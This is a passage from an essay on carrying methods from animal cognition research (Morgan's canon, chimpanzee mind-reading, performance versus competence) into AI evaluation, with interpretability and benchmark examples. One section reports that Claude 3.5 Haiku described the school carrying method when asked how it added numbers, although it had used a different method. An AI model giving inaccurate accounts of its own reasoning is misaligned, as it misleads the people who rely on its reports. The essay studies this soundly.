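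The second argument starts from people's tendency to see minds where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, almost everyone who watched a film of moving shapes described them in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. If researchers share this tendency, a rule that favors simple explanations might correct it.

Wrongly denying a capacity is as much an error as wrongly granting it. Suppose researchers have 100 ambiguous results, and the animal really has the higher capacity in 40 of them. Always choosing the lower explanation gives 40 wrong answers, and always choosing the higher one gives 60. The canon, which favors the lower explanation, gives fewer wrong answers only because the capacity is absent in most of these cases, which is what the researchers were trying to find out. They could also leave the ambiguous cases open. Fitzpatrick adds that a habit of denial can discourage good research.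 Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees tell one another where food is, although a lower explanation, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers, was available the whole time.

The third argument is Morgan's own, and it is evolutionary. Sober used to think it failed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, now think it works if one grants two assumptions:

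- An animal that has a higher faculty must also have a lower one.
- A new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

If a lower faculty was already enough to produce some behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think a higher one evolved. This argument seems right, but a faculty that evolved because it solved one problem may also be used on easier ones. The argument is therefore a safer guide to which faculties a species has than to what caused a particular action. It also doesn't obviously apply to an AI model, which did not acquire its abilities by natural selection.

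Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule that nobody should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. A researcher who says that a dog understands latches would still have to rule out trial and error, which was the useful part of the canon, but one who says it was trial and error would also need evidence, such as a record of the dog's early accidental successes.

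### Povinelli's problem

Sometimes it isn't clear that any evidence could favour one explanation over the other. In a series of experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for food. The low-ranking animal was more willing to approach food if its rival had not seen the experimenters hide it. It may have understood that the rival hadn't seen the food and so didn't know where it was. Or it may have followed a rule such as "stay away from food if a dominant was facing it when it was put there".

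In a control condition, one dominant chimpanzee watched the food being hidden and a different one then came in to compete. The low-ranking chimpanzees again behaved as if they knew who had seen what. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that the rule still explains the result, since the first dominant had faced the food and the second had not.

One argument holds that better controls can't settle whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour. A chimpanzee can't observe seeing or knowing directly. It has to infer them from something observable, such as which way a rival is facing, and it could use the same observation to predict what the rival will do without inferring any mental state. According to this argument, every mind-reader must therefore also have the behavioural categories that a behaviour-reader uses, so an explanation that includes mind-reading always assumes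 an additional ability.

One reply is that the idea of seeing explains all the experiments at once, whereas a behaviour-reader needs a new rule for each. Sober works this out with an example. The mind-reading model has two adjustable parameters: the chance that the chimpanzee takes the food if it believes its rival saw it, and the chance if it believes its rival didn't. A model with separate rules for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the rival's presence has six. To compare them, Sober uses the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard statistical score:

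score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of parameters

The six-parameter model must offset a difference of four, so it is preferred only if it makes the data more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the simpler model does.

This shows only that mind-reading can be the simpler hypothesis. A sceptic could propose one broad rule, "avoid food if a dominant has had an unobstructed line to it since it was last moved", which covers the same experiments with two parameters. Sober says he is not committed to his six-parameter model being the best of its kind.

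His 2018 proposal is more promising because it looks for a difference in behaviour. Suppose a chimpanzee taking food from a competitor can choose a hidden route over a visible one, and a quiet route over a noisy one. If a single belief about what the competitor can perceive drives both choices, they should be correlated, whereas choices driven by two separate rules should be independent. Suppose the chimpanzee thinks about its competitor on half the trials and guesses on the rest. If it makes each choice correctly 90% of the time when it thinks about the competitor, it will get each choice right on 70% of all trials and both right on 53%. Two separate rules that were each right 70% of the time would both be right on 49%. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 200 trials, and a chimpanzee that was more alert on some trials than others could also produce it.

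In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) objects instead to the standard of evidence. On her view, good evidence for a hypothesis comes from a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The chimpanzee experiments severely tested only the mind-reading hypothesis, because a sceptic can adjust the behaviour-reading rule to fit each new result. Sceptics can still weaken the case for mind-reading, but they have to identify an actual confound rather than just point out that some rule could explain the results.

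Povinelli and Vonk suggested a test that they thought could avoid the problem. A chimpanzee would put its head in two buckets, one red and one blue, and discover that it could see out of only the blue one. It would then see people wearing the buckets for the first time and choose which person to beg from. It could not have learned a rule about how people with red buckets behave, so it would have to draw on its own experience of seeing.

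Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019). Apes examined a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, it was opaque for some apes and see-through for others. They then watched a film in which a person went behind a similar-looking barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards the object's old location, as if expecting the person to search there.

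A determined sceptic could still explain this without saying that apes understand seeing. An ape might learn from its own experience to group the barrier with walls, and then apply an old rule about people behind walls. But the group would now be "things one can't see through", and the ape would be applying what it learned from its own view to someone else. A rule like that is hard to tell apart from a basic understanding of seeing, so the dispute is now partly about what to call it.

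### Comparing animals with an idealised human

Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, thinks that much of the dispute over chimpanzees' minds has always been about how demanding the standard should be. Chimpanzees respond to what others can see when they compete but mostly fail to when they cooperate. Sceptics conclude that they have no theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, because a real one would work in all sorts of situations. Buckner replies that people don't consistently meet this standard either, and that Povinelli, one of the sceptics, has conceded that we rarely use such abstract reasoning in everyday dealings with others.

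Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of making human performance the standard and then exaggerating how good it is. Morgan's canon doesn't protect against this mistake. His remedy comes from David Hume, who held that if people and animals do the same thing, we should explain it in the same way in both. A sceptic who explains a chimpanzee's success by a rule about faces and barriers should therefore check how often people rely on the same rule, though Hume's principle doesn't show that chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

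Buckner later extended the charge to AI in *Black Boxes, or Unflattering Mirrors?* Critics said neural networks were unlike human minds because they need too much data, break easily, can't be understood from outside and find tricks that earn rewards instead of real solutions. Buckner argues that each criticism relies on too flattering a view of people. For instance, a child may learn a word from one toy, but will have seen that toy from hundreds of angles. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a related bias, which is denying that a model's method is a real ability just because people do the task differently.

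The practical remedy is to test people too, as Mitchell's group did with the ConceptARC puzzles. People stated the intended rule 90% of the time and the models 70%. The models would have looked worse if the group had assumed that people always state the intended rule.

### What is simple for a network

People who doubt that a language model can reason usually offer one of two simpler explanations, that it has memorised the answers or that it is just predicting the next word.

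Memorising the answers to a large task is not simple, though it may rank low on Morgan's scale. A table of answers for adding any two numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, far more than any model has parameters. The method taught in school needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Memorising is easy when a task has a few dozen possible questions, as Farrer's chimpanzees showed, but a general method is simpler when the variations are endless.

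In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that moved from memorising answers to using a general method. They trained it to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those sums and failed on the rest. Much later in training it got the rest right too, by then using a method equivalent to adding rotations around a circle. The training penalised large parameters, which worked against keeping the memorised answers. So a preference for simplicity can favour the explanation that Morgan's canon would treat as the higher one.

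"Just predicting the next word" describes what developers reward in the first stage of training, but not how a model makes its predictions. A model can predict what follows "36 + 59 =" by looking it up in a table, carrying digits or using some method nobody has thought of. Likewise, knowing that Clever Hans tapped for carrots didn't settle whether he could count.

A model's large number of parameters does not make a rich explanation of its behaviour any less simple. Sober measures an explanation's simplicity by counting the quantities in it, not the parts of the thing it explains. A complete list of a network's parameters would let us reproduce its behaviour perfectly, but we would learn more from a short description that predicts most of that behaviour.

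### Looking inside

Morgan had to infer animals' mental processes from their behaviour, but AI researchers can also look inside a neural network, although what they find is hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has since been superseded. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features affected one another, then suppressed some of them in the real model to check that its output changed as expected.

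To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a stored fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the answer is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

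Neither of the obvious explanations was right. The model had not memorised the whole sum, though it had memorised a small table of last digits, and it had not carried anything. A test of its answers alone would have had trouble revealing this, and its own explanation was misleading. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of its method, at least when it answers without writing out any steps. (If it does write out the columns, the written steps may really be how it gets the answer.)

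The researchers also found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was active in tasks that didn't explicitly ask for a sum. For example, it was active when the model filled in the year of a journal citation, which required adding the volume number to a starting year. This resembles a successful transfer test, with the advantage that researchers could see that the same part of the network was involved.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable approximation leaves out some of what the model does. The published examples are mostly ones that worked, so they may make models' inner workings look tidier than they are.

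Looking inside a network also helps with Povinelli's problem, at least in part. Sober points out that data on stimuli and responses can't show how many inner steps connect them. In a network, researchers can change a step and observe the effect. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues did this in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), using a Llama model and short stories in which one character might or might not see what another did. By copying internal activity from one story to another, they could change the model's answer about what a character believed. They also identified a signal that carried information about whether one character could see the other.

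So the model formed an internal signal between reading the story and answering, and wasn't just matching the question to a familiar text. A follower of Povinelli could still say the signal represents a category of behaviour, "was in a position to watch", rather than an idea of seeing. Examining the network's internals can show what a signal responds to and affects, but researchers still have to decide how much of that a concept of seeing requires.

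### Calling an ability "functional"

Some animal researchers add the word "functional" to the name of an ability when they know only the behaviour and not what produces it. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less as the pups grow. Most definitions of teaching require the teacher to have some idea of what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown this in meerkats, so researchers call it functional teaching. In *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, Rane and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. A language model that passes tests of reasoning about mental states would have "functional Theory of Mind" until someone shows how it passes them.

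The label "functional theory of mind" is useful because it lets people report a result without first settling an argument about mechanisms. But "functional" already has other meanings. Many philosophers define a mental state by its function, meaning its causal role inside the system, so they could read the label as a claim about the mechanism. Meertens and colleagues use the word for another purpose, describing awareness in functional terms to avoid claims about consciousness.

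Saying that a program has functional addition leaves open how far the ability extends. Suppose one program looks up answers in a table of every sum up to three digits, and another works them out by carrying digits correctly. Both have functional addition and score 100% on a test of three-digit sums, but only the second can answer four-digit sums.

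## Failures that come from the test rather than the subject

Most of the controls described so far guard against crediting an animal or a model with an ability it lacks. The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because a subject can have an ability and still fail the test. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a subject is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular test.

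The classic example is a test that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave to babies. He observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it, and concluded that they don't understand it still exists. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that many later researchers disagree. A baby might know that the toy is there but soon forget about it, or be unable to coordinate lifting the cloth and reaching.

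Dogs had a similar problem with a test in which the experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that infers where the treat went should look behind the screen. Dogs often failed, and Voudouris and colleagues explain that the container distracted them, so they tracked it instead of the treat. Tracking the container can also lead a dog to the treat if the container comes to rest beside the correct screen. The dog then passes without inferring where the treat is, which may explain some early reports of success.

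Researchers have also tested dogs with a beam that has a container at each end. The experimenter puts food in one container and turns the beam. Dogs did badly after a half-turn, which puts an identical empty container where they last saw the food. They found the food after a quarter-turn, which leaves nothing in the old place. They failed when a barrier hid the quarter-turn, so they weren't finding the food by smell. This version is easier in one respect, because the food stays in its container and the dog only has to watch where the container goes.

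*Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a 2016 review by Thomas Zentall and Kristina Pattison, describes evidence that doesn't depend on searching. Dogs looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, and when an object seemed to have changed colour or size while out of sight. A dog can't do this by following a container, so the looking and search experiments support each other.

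### Monkeys with little reason to remember

In *How task format affects cognitive performance*, Schubiger, Kissling and Burkart (2016) let 15 marmosets watch food go into one of two cups, then made them wait before choosing. The monkeys chose correctly 59% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Oddly, they did as well after 25 seconds (68%) as after 5 (66%), but no better than chance after 15 or 20. They may not have been trying very hard, since a guess would earn food half the time anyway.

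The researchers then gave eight other marmosets and seven squirrel monkeys both the two-cup test and a version with nine cups, where a guess succeeds only 11% of the time. The monkeys got 59% right with two cups and 25% with nine. Schubiger and colleagues concluded that they did better with nine, but this depends on how one allows for guessing. Suppose a monkey remembers the right cup on a fraction *p* of trials and guesses among all *n* cups on the rest:

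score = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*

By this formula, the monkeys remembered on 18% of trials with two cups and 16% with nine, practically the same rate. The researchers instead divided the number of correct choices above chance by the square root of the number expected by chance. That expected number is much smaller with nine cups, so a monkey that remembered equally often in both versions would score almost four times higher with nine.

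Nine cups still make a better test, even if they don't make monkeys try harder. Lucky guesses are rarer, so the same number of trials gives about twice as precise an estimate of how often a monkey remembers. The effect of waiting was also clearer with nine cups, where accuracy fell from 34% after 5 seconds to 14% after 20.

There is stronger evidence that cup tests underrate marmosets. In *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test*, Sehner, Mobili and colleagues (2025) let 16 marmosets explore an enclosure in which one of three new objects held food. The marmosets returned a day later, when the same object held food again. Over ten sessions the enclosure filled with 30 objects. The researchers had stored all the new objects with the food beforehand, so that smell wouldn't give the right one away. The marmosets did very well on this test, but they did poorly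 when they had to remember for up to 30 seconds which of three cups hid food.

Unlike in the cup test, the objects in the enclosure all looked different, no experimenter was present, and the marmosets had 15 minutes to explore, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. But if an animal can remember a hiding place for a day, memories fading within half a minute are unlikely to explain its failure on the cup test.

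### Macphail's argument

In 1982 the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that this problem affects every comparison between species. If one species passes a test and another fails, the second may be less intelligent, or it may have different senses, care less about the reward, or find the format of the task awkward. Macphail thought that nobody had ruled out these other explanations, so he proposed as a starting hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence.

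A test can be unfair even when every animal gets the same apparatus. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) points out that most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind, while most females are not. If food were always under a red cup rather than a green one, females could seem better at learning only because they see the difference more easily. Researchers avoid this by using yellow and blue, or black and white.

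Motivation is harder to equalise, because researchers can't make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat. In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed testing each species at several levels of hunger instead. If rats pass at every level and fish fail at every level, hunger doesn't explain the difference. Researchers can vary the size of the reward or the type of signal in the same way. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since four factors with three levels each make 81, and someone can always suggest a factor that nobody has varied.

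Macphail is right that a single failure proves little. His argument is less convincing when an animal has failed in many different test formats, unless whoever blames the test can say which change would let the animal succeed.

Apes usually take pointing tests from inside a cage, for the experimenter's safety, while dogs have nothing in their way. To test whether this affects results, Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs in a child's playpen. In one study, the barrier made no difference to how well the dogs used the pointing gesture, though they more often chose neither cup. In another, dogs behind the barrier did no better than chance, and again often made no choice. If refusals count as errors, a dog that refuses on 30% of trials and is right on 70% of the others will score 49% overall, about what it would score by guessing.

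So the cage may explain some of the apes' difficulty with pointing. But a playpen was probably less familiar to these dogs than a cage is to an ape that lives in one, so the effect on apes could be smaller.

### What a model reads and what it has to write

Language models have something like a sensory problem with numbers. They read text in tokens, and a token can be a group of digits. A model that splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left will read 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 7654 as 765 and 4. To add them, it has to combine digits from different positions within their groups. If the user types 1,234,567 and 7,654, the commas make the groups line up.

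Voudouris and colleagues cite work by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse in which models became much better at arithmetic once this problem was reduced. The earlier errors were therefore poor evidence that the models couldn't add, though they were good evidence that someone who typed long numbers without commas would get wrong answers.

A test question can also be harder than the skill it tests. Suppose a tester asks a model which sentence is grammatical, "The keys to the cabinet are here" or "The keys to the cabinet is here". To answer, the model has to understand the question and the word "grammatical" as well as the sentences. The tester can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, because the model was trained to predict text. According to Mitchell's lecture, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that several fairly small models could distinguish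 grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when tested this way, but did badly when asked. Comparing probabilities needs controls too, because a model may assign a higher probability to a sentence only because its words often occur together.

In 2025 a dispute broke out over failures on much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy eventually fell to zero. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. The models had to write out every move, which at ten tokens per move comes to about 330,000 tokens, several times more than they could write.

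Alex Lawsen made this objection in a reply and also pointed out a more embarrassing error. Another puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river, with rules about who could be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the scoring still counted the models as having failed.

These objections don't explain everything. One model could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Accuracy on the tower also collapsed at sizes for which the full answer would have fitted. But a small, constant error rate can produce a steep fall without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight discs only 8% of the time.

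Lawsen also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that would print the moves. This avoids the length limit, which made the original test too hard for reasons unrelated to planning. But programming the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorized the program, and the new test may be too easy. Developers have since replaced all the models involved.

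### Text and pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues, who ran the factor analysis of 156 models, also compared ten models from 2025 with people on three tests, given in both text and pictures. In the spatial memory test, tokens appear one at a time in a set of boxes, and the subject must find them all without guessing boxes that can't contain one. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. A perfect score is 1.

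| Hard version | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Picture and text | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Picture only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

People did about equally well in every format, while all three models did much worse with pictures alone. Only 11 people took part, all aged 18 to 29, and each model did each version three times. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4 is far too large to be due to chance, but Gemini 3 Pro's picture score varied a lot from run to run.

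The same 11 people took a card-sorting test, in which the subject has to discover a rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The best models did about as well as people with both text and pictures. On the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.82 with text and 0.79 with pictures, and people scored 0.83 and 0.81. Some other models' scores dropped much more when the test used pictures. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

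The third test used Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with one missing. On multiple-choice text puzzles, GPT-5 got 54% right and nine people got 43%. On picture puzzles, GPT-5 got 28% and the best of the ten models got 49%, while people in an earlier study got 81%. The change in scores can't all be due to the format, because the puzzles themselves also differed. The text puzzles used strings of characters, with rules such as having an even number of vowels, and the picture puzzles used shapes.

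The errors on the memory test are more informative than the scores. On the hard picture version, Claude Sonnet 4 used all 144 guesses. On average, 83 pointed to places with no box, and another 44 contained no usable answer. It failed to read the picture or to give coordinates, so its results are almost no evidence about its ability to keep track of tokens. Gemini 3 Pro never pointed to a place with no box, but about a quarter of its guesses were for boxes it should have ruled out. It made no such mistakes when the test was in text.

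Giving coordinates wasn't GPT-5's main problem either. When the researchers added text that only described what the picture already showed, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, even though it still had to give coordinates.

Whether poor vision excuses a model's failure on pictures depends on the claim being tested. It is a fair excuse if the claim is that the model can keep track of changing information, just as colour-blindness is for a marmoset, and the text score is good evidence for that claim. But poor vision counts against the claim that a model can do almost everything people can, because many human tasks involve looking at things. Google DeepMind's list of ten abilities includes perception for this reason. Converting pictures to text would remove the limit in practice only if the model could do it itself, since a person who has to describe every picture is doing part of the job.

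These results show that a model's text score can be a very bad guide to its picture score, even on the same task, though they can't show how well the models of late 2026 handle pictures.

### Matching conditions without giving the answer

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should put people and machines under the same constraints before comparing them. For example, an image-recognition program may mistake one object for another after changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see. Voudouris and colleagues take such failures as evidence that these programs don't recognise objects the way people do. But human eyes see sharply only at the centre of their view, so part of the difference may be that the program receives details people miss. A fairer test would blur the program's input in a similar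 way.

Researchers can also put people under a machine's constraints. A program that has to choose a label from a fixed list may call a patch of static a penguin, while a person who could answer freely would say it was static. But when people have to choose from the program's labels, they pick the same one as the program more often than chance.

Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar in the memory test. The models could always see a record of their earlier guesses, so the researchers tested people both with and without one. On the hard text version, people scored 0.84 without the record and 0.97 with it. Comparing the models only with people who had no record would have made the models look better at keeping track, when they just had less to remember.

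Matching conditions in this way can also change what a test measures. With the record in view, this is no longer a test of holding information in memory, only of using it. Further help can take away that part too. In some runs, the researchers gave models notes before each guess, listing the boxes they had opened and those that had already held each kind of token. On the hard text version, GLM-4.5V's score rose from 0.54 to 0.85. But a simple program that avoided the listed boxes would make very few mistakes, so the higher score is weak evidence that the model could keep track by itself. (The notes didn't help reliably across all the models.)

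Similarly, telling GPT-4o the order of the words in the transitive inference test would leave it little to infer, but if it were told only that there is an order, it would still have to work out what the order is.

### One task in several formats

Testers can separate these cases by giving the same problems in several formats and trying each kind of help on a subject known to lack the ability. In a made-up example, a tester has 100 small street maps and asks two models for the shortest route from a depot to a house. She also tests a simple program that can't plan and always takes the next step with the smallest number beside it.

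| Format | Model A | Model B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the map | 30% | 30% | – |
| Picture, asked only to copy out the streets and lengths | 33% | 80% | – |
| Written list of the streets and lengths | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| The same list, with the total distance to the house for each possible next step | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Listing the total distances gives too much help, as the last row shows. The simple program can't plan a route, but it gets every route right with those numbers, so a score of 99% in this format isn't evidence of planning. The written list of streets is fair help for a test of planning, because the program still gets only 25% with it.

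If reading the map is the only obstacle, a model should find the route whenever it reads the map correctly and can plan:

expected picture score = share of maps read correctly × score with the written list

For Model A, this gives 0.33 × 0.90, or 30%, which matches its score, so poor reading accounts for its failures. For Model B, it gives 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, far above its actual 30%. Model B can read most of the maps and can plan routes, but it doesn't reliably do both together. The calculation assumes that hard-to-read maps are no harder to plan on. The tester can check this by seeing whether each model fails on the same maps it misreads.

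She could then ask Model B to copy out the streets first and plan the route from its own copy. If its score rises to about 72%, it already had the abilities it needed but didn't use them without prompting. Unlike the list of total distances, this instruction gives the model no information about the map, so the improvement would come from the model's own abilities. But a user who sent only a photograph of a map, without the instruction to copy out the streets, would still get the right route 30% of the time.
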